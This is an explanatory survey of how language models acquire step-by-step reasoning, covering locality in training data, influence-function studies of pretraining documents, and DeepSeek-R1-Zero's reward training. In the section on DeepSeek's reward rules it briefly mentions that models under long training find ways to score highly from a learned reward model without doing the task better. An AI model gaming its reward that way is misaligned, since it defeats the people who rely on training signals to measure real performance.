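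A locally trained network could answer almost perfectly in one pass when its samples had included both variables, so it had enough layers for this kind of question. The gap on held-out pairs therefore came from missing data, not the limit on serial computation. Versions with 4 million and 87 million parameters, and a wider one with only three layers, showed much the same gap. A tiny version with under 9,000 parameters failed to learn the net at all.

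The theorem fits the trained models only roughly. Prystawski and colleagues report that transformers tend to fall back on a target's overall frequency where the theorem predicts an even guess, and they could not explain why. This tendency was clearest in the wrong-locality condition, where direct estimates for held-out pairs differed from the overall frequencies by a mean squared error of only 0.02 to 0.03. For the locally trained models, which showed the reasoning gap, the figure was about 0.12, close to the 0.13 for scaffolded estimates, so a simple fallback on overall frequencies doesn't describe their errors.

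Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. With free generation, a locally trained model reached its final accuracy after about 200 million tokens. A fully observed model, trained with no pairs held out so that it could learn the answers outright, needed about 650 million tokens to match that accuracy by direct prediction. With still more training, the fully observed model could do better than the local model, and the local model had to write ten chains for every estimate.

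### What took the place of human text

Human text includes worked solutions that demonstrate reasoning, but even prose that contains no reasoning groups related facts into documents. The small transformers' training data had only this grouping, which was enough to make intermediate steps useful. A system trained on sensor logs or game records might benefit from intermediate steps for the same reason, provided the records kept strongly connected events together. Training data written by a search algorithm can also include the steps themselves.

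The researchers helped the models by drawing the neighbourhoods from the true net, which no real record-keeper has, and by choosing pairs with strong connections. The format of the samples matters even more for elicitation, because every sample named its target at the top and gave the target's value last, after a list of other variables. The models therefore wrote intermediate values before the answer by default, and the researchers had to insert the target's name early to get an immediate answer. The original GPT-3 answered immediately by default and needed worked examples or a trigger phrase to write steps. Locality can explain why steps help once a model writes them, but not why a model would start to write them.

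Prystawski and colleagues state several other limits. Their results apply most closely to zero-shot prompting, because their prompts contained no examples of reasoning. The worlds consisted of simple true-or-false statements, whereas people often reason with abstract principles, which makes it much harder to choose a useful next step. The chains were also short. According to their slides on the work, the smallest set of variables needed to separate a pair generally contained only one or two.

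### Separate facts in larger models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) report the closest test in full-size language models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models had also trained on hundreds of similar two-step questions, with answers, about other characters.

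When the two facts came from separate documents, all four models answered the individual questions well and usually combined the facts correctly with a chain of thought. Without one, their accuracy was no better than chance. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer without a chain of thought. It could also do so without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts. The locality explanation predicts this, since facts learned together need no intermediate step.

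Separating two facts in the training data makes an immediate answer harder, but doesn't always rule it out. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts about people, such as a fictional character's favourite programming language. They then asked questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created that language. No document could have contained both facts, but the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without a chain of thought. The researchers could not explain why using one fact from pretraining made such a difference.

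They did suggest why two separately learned facts might fail to combine. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the internal form it learned for the output may not work as an input. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the written name re-enters the network at the bottom layer like any other word.

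In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a mechanism of this kind. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and many two-step combinations of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions directly, but only if the second fact had already been the second step of a training question. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed, however long they trained it.

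Its lower layers still worked out the intermediate item correctly in these cases, but its upper layers could not look up the next fact. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues then changed the network to run the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could look up facts as the first did. Accuracy on the questions that had failed rose to 97% when the first fact had appeared in training combinations, and to 84% when neither fact had. On questions in ordinary language drawn from Wikidata, a database of facts, the figures were 79% and 66%.

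Locality, or how facts are spread over the data, determines which questions need an intermediate step, but the network's design helps determine whether the model has to write that step down. A network that can feed its own intermediate result back into itself may be able to combine separate facts without writing the step down.

### Analogies and arithmetic

Locality should also matter for problems other than looking up facts. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, tested this with analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Their small transformers learned relations between positions on a hidden grid. Each token belonged to one of two groups, and analogies that mixed the groups were very rare in training. The models did poorly on mixed analogies when they answered directly but well when they first named the relation between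 A and B. They didn't need this step for a relation visible on the surface, such as adding brackets around a word, even when the words came from different groups. Unlike the Bayes-net models, they were trained on demonstrations of such steps, which appeared in a tenth of their training data.

The pattern was weaker in five Llama models trained on human text. All five did better on "near" analogies, whose words come from related subjects, than on "far" ones. Chain-of-thought prompting tended to help with the far analogies, as locality predicts, but the size of the effect varied, and in Llama2-70b the effect was reversed. Russin and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from 60 problems and five models. They also tested whether reasoning in steps keeps similar items from interfering with each other. Similar words misled the better models when they had to solve two analogies at once, but one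 of these models did significantly worse when asked to write out each possible reading first.

Arithmetic is a more natural fit, because almost every long sum is new but made of familiar parts. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) develops this idea theoretically, with the example of a model trained only on products of single digits, multiplication by 10 and addition. The problem 7 × 26 is not in that training data, but a rule can break it down into steps that are: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. In this framework, the rule that generates the sub-questions is separate from the model that answers them. With free generation, the transformer had to choose the sub-questions itself, though in a much simpler world.

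### When steps help without a gap in the data

Steps can be useful even to a learner that has seen the start and the end of a problem together, as the counting learner that Wang and colleagues analysed in 2026 does in every example in its prompt. The analysis gives the number of examples that this learner needs to identify the most likely outcome for every starting state, up to constant factors:

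| What the examples show | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Start and end only | log(k/δ) / (μ Δ_Q²) |
| All states, a different rule at each step | log(Tk/δ) / (q Δ²) |
| All states, the same rule at each step | About log(k/δ) / (T π Δ_P²) for long chains, plus a term that also shrinks as 1/T |

Here T is the number of steps, k is the number of possible states and δ is the accepted chance of failure. μ, q and π describe how often the rarest state appears at the start, at any step and in the long run, respectively. Each Δ is a margin, the smallest lead in probability that the most likely outcome has over any other. Δ_Q is the margin for the whole problem, and the others are for single steps.

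When each step follows a different rule, whether the chain is worthwhile depends largely on the margins. Accumulated noise usually makes the margin for the whole problem, Δ_Q, small, which favours the chain. But Wang and colleagues give a two-step example in which one uncertain step has a margin of only 0.2, while the whole problem has a margin of 0.28. Other factors aside, the learner then needs about twice as many examples with the chain as without it.

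Finding the climate of France's capital would fall under "a different rule at each step", since finding a capital and finding a climate are different skills. The counting analysis would therefore predict no 1/T saving. The intermediate step still helps because the learner lacks direct evidence, a case the counting analysis doesn't cover. The two theories describe different benefits, and a real problem may have either or both.

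Wang and colleagues tested their predictions on pretrained models without further training. They gave DeepSeek-Math-7B between 8 and 60 examples of two-step problems with invented random rules. Examples with worked steps helped more when both steps used the same rule, and their relative advantage grew with the noise. When the rules differed, worked steps sometimes gave no advantage. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern on questions such as which city is the third largest in the second largest US state, with the rankings included in the prompt. Steps helped more when both rankings used population, or both used area, than when the question mixed the two. These tests measure what a model learns from its prompt, so they provide little evidence about how its pretraining data made steps useful.

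*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that a model carries results from one step to the next. It scrambled finished chains of thought and measured how much they still helped. Even chains with all their words shuffled worked better than no chain, and keeping short runs of about three words intact restored much of the lost benefit. Control experiments ruled out simple copying of the answer as the main explanation. The paper concludes that the benefit comes mostly from words that appear near each other and much less from the overall progression of the argument.

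This contradicts the Bayes-net experiment less than it may seem to. The small transformers learned from lists in random order, so they too could presumably use shuffled values. The scrambled chains also already contained the intermediate results that the original writer had worked out. A model that writes its own chain has to produce those results itself, which it can do only if its training has taught it the individual links. For language models, that depends on what the pretraining documents contain.

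## Which pretraining documents shape a model's worked solutions

To find the source of a model's reasoning steps, researchers can estimate which pretraining documents made a solution it wrote more probable, or they can change the pretraining data and train another model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took the first approach with two Cohere models in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked whether a model that solves an arithmetic problem retrieves the answer from documents it has seen or applies a method it learned from documents about other problems.

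### Estimating the influence of one document

Deleting a document, retraining the model and comparing the results would measure the document's effect exactly, but this is impractical for millions of documents. An influence function uses only the trained model to estimate the rate at which the log-probability of a completion, the text a model writes in reply to a prompt, would change if one document counted for slightly more in training.

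Training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average loss over N documents, where the loss L(x, θ) is high if the model gives document x a low probability. Giving x an extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimize to

(1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ).

The best parameters, θ*, then shift at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ*). The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the document's loss rises fastest, and the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If f is the log-probability of the completion, the influence of the document is

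I(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*).

The influence score is positive when the parameter change that makes the document more probable also makes the completion more probable. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves around the trained parameters. In a model with one parameter, ∇f = 2, ∇L = −3 and H = 6 give a score of 1, and doubling H halves the score.

The full Hessian for 7 billion parameters would have about 49 billion billion entries, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, using 100,000 sampled documents and treating the layers as independent. They included only the parameters of the feed-forward network in each layer and treated attention as fixed. They also compressed the gradients of the completions to fit them in memory.

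A document can make a solution more probable without making the model more accurate, so the researchers tested the effect on accuracy by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, some of which required subtraction or counting. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and fine-tuned again, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning data, but the same test on pretraining documents would have required far too much compute.

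### Eighty questions and five million documents

The two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, came from Cohere's Command R series and had the same pretraining data. Each received 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The researchers chose types of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time with a step-by-step prompt. They calculated influence on the whole completion, including the chain of thought.

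Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. The researchers therefore sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, from across the training run. They divided each score by the information content of the completion (its negative log-probability) to compare long completions with short ones.

Documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type, such as two slope questions with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did reasoning questions of different types. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly didn't show it either. Most of the correlation seemed to come from the procedure used in the solutions, and some from how they laid out their steps.

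The researchers then read the top of the rankings, with help from a larger model that searched for answers:

| What the top-ranked documents contained | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a factual question, in the top 500 | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| The answer to a reasoning question, in the top 500 | 7.4% of questions | None |
| A method for calculating a slope, in the top 100 | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

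The larger model's figure for facts may be lower only because its questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. For the reasoning questions, the researchers counted an answer even if its steps were in separate documents, and they still almost never found one.

An answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample, so the researchers also searched a random part of the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. This is good evidence against retrieval for the sums, but the evidence is weaker for slopes and linear equations, where the same search found answers to only three steps.

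The slope documents show what the models may have used instead. One is a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) to find the equation of a line. Another is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the same formula. Neither works through an example with numbers, yet both ranked highly for influence on solutions that do. For other questions, the influential documents often contained similar arithmetic or algebra, sometimes with much larger or smaller numbers.

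Individual documents also tended to have less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the information in the completion. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. A result from the larger model is less consistent with this interpretation, since the top documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. The researchers suggest this could be noise, and for one of the questions the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

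### Code and the procedures it contains

Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as their share of the sample would predict. Other code sources appeared about twice as often as predicted. Both were similarly overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that made the solutions less probable.

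The idea that code teaches models to reason in steps is older. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) calls it one of the most popular theories of where chain-of-thought ability comes from. As evidence, it mentions that text-davinci-002 used chains of thought well while text-davinci-001 could not. Kojima and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because the prompt "Let's think step by step" also made text-davinci-001 far more accurate. The rankings are better evidence, but they can't prove that a model learns to carry out a procedure from code that implements it.

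In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, tested that directly. They fine-tuned models on the source code of invented arithmetic functions and, for half of the functions, also on results for particular inputs. The models could then often execute the other functions, for which they had seen only the code. For Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, training on the code of one function helped about as much as training on 100 worked executions. The models also needed the examples from the first half, which showed how code relates to results. Even then, they executed a function less reliably than when the prompt contained its code.

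Pretraining data contain both code and worked examples, so a base model could plausibly learn procedures in the same way. But Cook and colleagues started from models that had already finished pretraining, so their experiment can't show how much of an ordinary model's arithmetic comes from this kind of learning.

### How far the rankings reach

The largest weakness in the evidence from Ruis and colleagues is that they ranked documents from a sample of only 2.5 billion tokens. If the models rely on documents too rare to appear in that sample, the rankings would contain only less influential documents, and the conclusion about retrieval could be backwards. The researchers consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and the correlations were strong. It would also be odd for a model to need very rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

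The study also tested only three tasks, all simple mathematics that the models had nearly mastered, and the correlations did not extend from one type of problem to another. The results are therefore better evidence that models inherit particular procedures, such as how to find a slope, than that they inherit a general ability to reason. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that commonsense examples worked poorly as a prompt for arithmetic.

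The choice of models matters most for elicitation. The researchers calculated the documents' gradients with the base models, but the completions came from versions that had also been trained to follow instructions, and the analysis left out that extra training data. The prompts also asked for steps. The rankings can therefore suggest where the content of the steps came from, but they can't separate that from whatever made the models start writing steps. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to reasoning examples used in fine-tuning and found that difficult problems in both mathematics and code had the most influence on mathematical reasoning.

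### Adding reasoning text to pretraining

Changing the pretraining data gives more direct evidence of cause. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One used only a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers made up 20% of the data. These came from a large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens for one model, from 1.2 million long chains of thought by strong models for another, and from both sources for the third.

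The table gives average mathematics scores in per cent. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on reasoning examples, giving the first model twice as much of this training to see whether it could catch up. The second column includes harder competition problems, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reasoning text in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
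| None added | 47.2 | 48.1 (twice the fine-tuning) |
| Long chains of thought | 52.6 | 50.5 |
| Large, varied collection | 75.6 | 60.8 |
| Both | 72.4 | 64.7 |

Even with twice the fine-tuning, the first model didn't match the weakest of the others. A large gap remained after reward training. The model that had seen both collections averaged 56.7% over eight tests, while the model without added reasoning text averaged 37.9%.

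The 47.2% in the first row matters as much as the increase. That model was trained without an added reasoning collection, but its data included plenty of ordinary mathematics and code, with whatever explanations those pages contained. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding solutions to human text. Adding the large collection also increased the amount of mathematics, which made up 56% of it, so the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone. Scores on commonsense and reading tests barely moved with that collection, from 75.6% to 76.5%.

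Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality during pretraining, but their comparison can't fully separate variety from repetition. The small collection has only 1.2 million examples. Filling 20% of a trillion tokens with it would take about 167,000 tokens per example, so the model must have seen the collection many times.

In a second experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, drawing documents from the same educational and mathematical web pages. For one model, they had Qwen3-8B write an expert's thoughts about each document and added these to the end. That model solved 50.1% of GSM8K problems and 21.8% of problems in the harder MATH set, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the other model. The model without the added thoughts was trained on about three times as many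 documents, so the difference did not come from more web data.

The added text contained knowledge from Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned to reason, so some of the gain may come from one model copying another. A stronger teacher does not seem to be essential, because in a related test with a smaller student, thoughts written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model generally worked better than those from a 7-billion-parameter one. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) used a similar approach to continue training Gemma2-9B on science and law, and the resulting model wrote longer reasoning for harder problems.

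### How much reasoning text, and what else it needs

More reasoning text isn't always better. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, varying the mix of general mathematical web text and worked solutions. They then measured its perplexity on the written solutions in GSM8K, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 5.96 with no added solutions, 4.99 when they made up 20% of the data, 5.86 at 50%, and 1,831 with solutions alone. Much of the increase at high proportions came from repetition, since the model trained only on solutions went through the same 277 million tokens about 36 times. The experiment doesn't show how many problems the model could solve, because it measured only prediction.

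The same researchers used an invented world to separate facts from their use in reasoning. Each fact gave the state that follows from a given state and action. The models saw every fact by itself, but only some of the facts appeared in chains of several steps. Models trained on a mixture of single facts and chains did better on test chains that used the other facts than models trained on either alone. Prystawski and colleagues had found that steps help only when a model has learned reliable links, and here the models also needed practice in joining those links.

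For a simplified transformer, Huang and colleagues derived approximately how much of the training weight should go to single facts:

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)),

where z is the length of the chains multiplied by the fraction of facts that appear in them. If 70% of the facts appear in chains, β is about 0.54 for two-step chains and 0.60 for four-step chains. Longer chains therefore call for more plain facts. The researchers' explanation is that long chains use up more of a fixed training budget and leave less of it for learning the facts themselves.

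### Taking worked examples out

The opposite experiment, pretraining a model on a large corpus with the worked solutions removed, would better test whether models learn their steps from such text. The nearest result concerns rules of conduct instead of mathematics. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) continued the training of Gemma 3 12B on 50 million tokens about a charter for how a model should behave. When the charter conflicted with other goals, the model followed it 65% of the time, up from 22% before the training. When the training text discussed the charter but included no worked examples of applying it, the rate rose only to 37%, so the examples accounted for most of the gain.

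Removing every demonstration from web text would be difficult, and developers are instead adding more to their training data. Huang and colleagues note that the open model Olmo 3 was trained on chains of thought in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, and that Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining included examples of the kind used for fine-tuning. Some researchers begin with abstract data generated by simple algorithms, as in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), but then continue with ordinary language, code or mathematics. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on many chains of thought written by other models.

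## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning rewarded rather than prompted

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how they trained it from a base model by rewarding correct answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. They suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

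Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes this training as rewarding correct answers instead of teaching the model to follow reasoning examples that people had selected. That is accurate for the reward training, but the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining. Its starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek did not deliberately add text written by other models, but some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit the base model's exposure to reasoning with its ability to produce plausible solutions, which reward training could then pick out and reinforce.

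### From question to reward

Software first inserted each training question into a fixed template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons "in the mind" and then gives the answer, with markers around each part. It contains no solved problem. The model then wrote 16 complete answers to each question, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers differed.

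Simple rules scored each answer. In mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, software ran the model's code on a set of tests. An equally weighted format reward checked that the reasoning was inside its markers. No rule assessed whether the reasoning made sense. Guo and colleagues chose not to use another neural network to score the reasoning, because a model in long training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without doing the task better. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

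Each step of training used 32 questions, and therefore 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

The template works much like a trigger phrase. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the reasoning these models write, describes it as a system prompt that restricts the model's output to a particular reasoning format. R1-Zero therefore received a prompt to reason with every training question, and reward training determined what it wrote within that format.

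### The group-relative update

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to a question with each other. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Two other parts of the algorithm limit how fast the model can change.

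If two of the eight answers in a group are correct, the accuracy rewards alone have a mean of 2/8 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two correct answers are strongly encouraged, while the same total discouragement is spread over the six wrong ones.

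Every token in an answer has the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more probable along with the steps that mattered. Training favors useful steps over useless ones only across many answers, because useful steps appear more often in the correct ones.

If all eight answers are wrong, every accuracy reward equals the mean, so every advantage based on accuracy is zero. The model then learns nothing from the accuracy reward, however close some of the attempts came. The same happens when all eight are correct. The format reward may still differ between answers, but the model learns from it only where to put the markers.

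The model must therefore already solve a problem occasionally before the accuracy reward can help it solve that problem more often. With groups of 16 attempts, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will produce at least one correct answer in 81% of groups. At a 1% success rate, this falls to 15% of groups, and at 0.01% to about one group in 600.

What the starting model tends to write therefore matters. A model that always answered immediately would almost never solve a problem too long for a single pass, so it would have few successes to learn from. A base model trained on human text can already write worked solutions, and the template makes it more likely to do so. Some of those solutions are correct, and the update can reinforce them.

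### What the starting model could already do

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured these habits in six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 problems from the MATH set. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the six to answer the question rather than continue the text. DeepSeek's template made it more likely to answer. The paper also measured pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct (pass@k for k answers). With a suitable template, every model produced correct answers often enough for training to reward them.

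DeepSeek's own results are consistent with this. MATH has five levels of difficulty, and R1-Zero already solved about 55% of the hardest problems early in training and about 90% by the end.

A template that helps one base model can harm another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when it received only the question, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. A smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.1% without a template and 7.9% with DeepSeek's. Given suitable training questions, reward training brought the smaller model to about 40% with either prompt. Measured with DeepSeek's template, this was a gain of about 32 points, but most of it restored an ability that the template had suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why the question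 alone worked so well. They found that a Llama model gained more from reward training after extra pretraining on mathematics.

### Changing the instruction during training

If the training prompt helps select the kind of text that reward training reinforces, changing the instruction should change the style of reasoning. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* by training five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 mathematics problems using GRPO. The copies differed only in the instruction before each question and in the markers that the format reward required. One instruction asked the model to use relevant examples, although the prompt contained none.

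The table gives average percentage scores across five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The untrained model scored 40.6% without any of these instructions.

| Instruction | Used only as a prompt | Used during reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Think through the reasoning | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| Make a plan | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Write code | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Recall relevant knowledge | 40.2 | 44.0 |
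| Use examples (none supplied) | 26.1 | 47.6 |

When used only as prompts, all five instructions lowered the model's average score. The last one lowered it most because the model could no longer produce usable code and scored zero on the programming test. After reward training, every copy scored higher than the original model, and the copies reasoned in recognizably different ways. The small differences between the trained copies' scores mean little, since the last copy leads the first by only 0.6 points, less than one more correct answer on the 30-problem AIME test would add to the average.

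A tester who tried these instructions on the untrained model would have concluded that none was useful. But their effect on a fixed model did not predict their value in training, where the accuracy reward could improve whatever kind of text they prompted the model to write.

### Higher scores and longer answers

The best-known result for R1-Zero is its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. The model's average accuracy was 15.6% before reward training. The first version of the preprint, from January 2025, gives 71.0% after training, while the revised version gives 77.9%. The revised figure is the one to use, because it also appears in Nature Asia's press release for the version that *Nature* published later in 2025. Both versions of the preprint report 86.7% when the model answers each problem several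 times and its most common answer is counted.

The test problems might have leaked into the training data, since the base model's data ran to July 2024. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot remove paraphrases. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, held after the data ended, so leaked problems are unlikely to explain most of its ability.

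The answers became much longer as accuracy rose. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero on their 500 MATH problems. The average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Wrong answers may be longer than correct ones because harder problems require more work and also produce more errors.

Allowing longer answers seems to have helped with at least some problems. At step 8,200 of training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. The theory of serial computation would predict this if the old limit had been cutting off solutions that needed more steps.

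But Liu and colleagues showed that longer answers can also result from a flaw in the algorithm. The form of GRPO they analyse divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length in tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 then counts for −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while favouring short correct answers because each of their tokens gets more weight.

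They also criticize dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies each reward's difference from the mean by about four. If half the answers are correct, it multiplies the difference by two.

Removing both divisions from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its reasoning performance about the same. Its answers still grew longer while its reward rose, but they stopped growing when the reward levelled off, whereas ordinary GRPO kept making them longer. The corrected version also made wrong answers much shorter. This suggests that only some growth in length accompanies real improvement, but an experiment on a model this small can't establish how much of R1-Zero's growth did.

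Reward training doesn't always lengthen answers. In experiments by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, answers first became shorter and then regained some of their length. The copy trained to "think" averaged 1,039 tokens on four of the tests, compared with 1,036 for the untrained model, although it was much more accurate.

### The "aha moment"

While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero stopped its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues use "aha moment" for a sudden increase in this kind of reconsideration during training. The word "wait" was almost absent from the model's reasoning at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Words from a broader list of ten, including "mistake", "check"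 and "however", appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that a model is reconsidering what it has written.

R1-Zero was not shown solutions with such corrections during reward training, so it seemed to have discovered the behaviour through reward. Liu and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on their 500 problems with DeepSeek's template. The base model already wrote similar passages. Partway through a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

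Such passages are hard to count because people use "wait" and "check" for many purposes. Liu and colleagues searched for a short list of more specific phrases, such as "double-check" and "think again", and counted a passage only if another language model also classified the answer as reconsidering earlier work. By this measure, nearly all the base models they studied showed some self-correction before any reward training. The most common phrases varied between model families, which the researchers think reflects differences in pretraining data.

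R1-Zero corrected itself more often than its base model did. The most natural reading of both sets of results is that reward training made an existing habit much more common. But R1-Zero's answers were also about eight times as long as the base model's, so if DeepSeek's five- to sevenfold increase refers to total counts, reflective words may not have become more frequent per page of reasoning. Steady growth in length can't explain the sharp rise in "wait" near the end of training, but that rise came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum length.

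Liu and colleagues tested whether self-correction makes R1-Zero's final answers more accurate. For each question on which the model sometimes reconsidered its work, they sampled 100 answers and compared those with self-correction to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-correction were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit of self-correction, because the model has more reason to correct an attempt that has gone wrong, so the answers with corrections may have started from a worse position. Self-correction could also help during training by leading the model to try more approaches, which this comparison doesn't measure.

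### What DeepSeek-R1 added

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and the model was poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, which, unlike R1-Zero, learned from examples before its reward training. The company gathered thousands of these examples, called cold-start data, mostly by having R1-Zero solve problems and keeping the correct, readable solutions. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

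DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. First, it fine-tuned the base model on the initial examples. Second, it trained the model with rewards. Third, it used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 of other kinds, and fine-tuned the original base model on all of them. Fourth, it trained this new model with rewards. The table shows percentage scores on AIME 2024, on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

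| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the initial examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After the first reward training | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The initial examples made R1 much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but left it 19 points behind on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute that shortfall to the small number of examples. R1's score of 59.0% was still far above the base model's 15.6%, and reaching it took only thousands of examples and no reward training of the model itself. A base model that can change this much after so little imitation probably had most of the necessary skills already. The examples did depend on reward training indirectly, since they were based on solutions R1-Zero had written.

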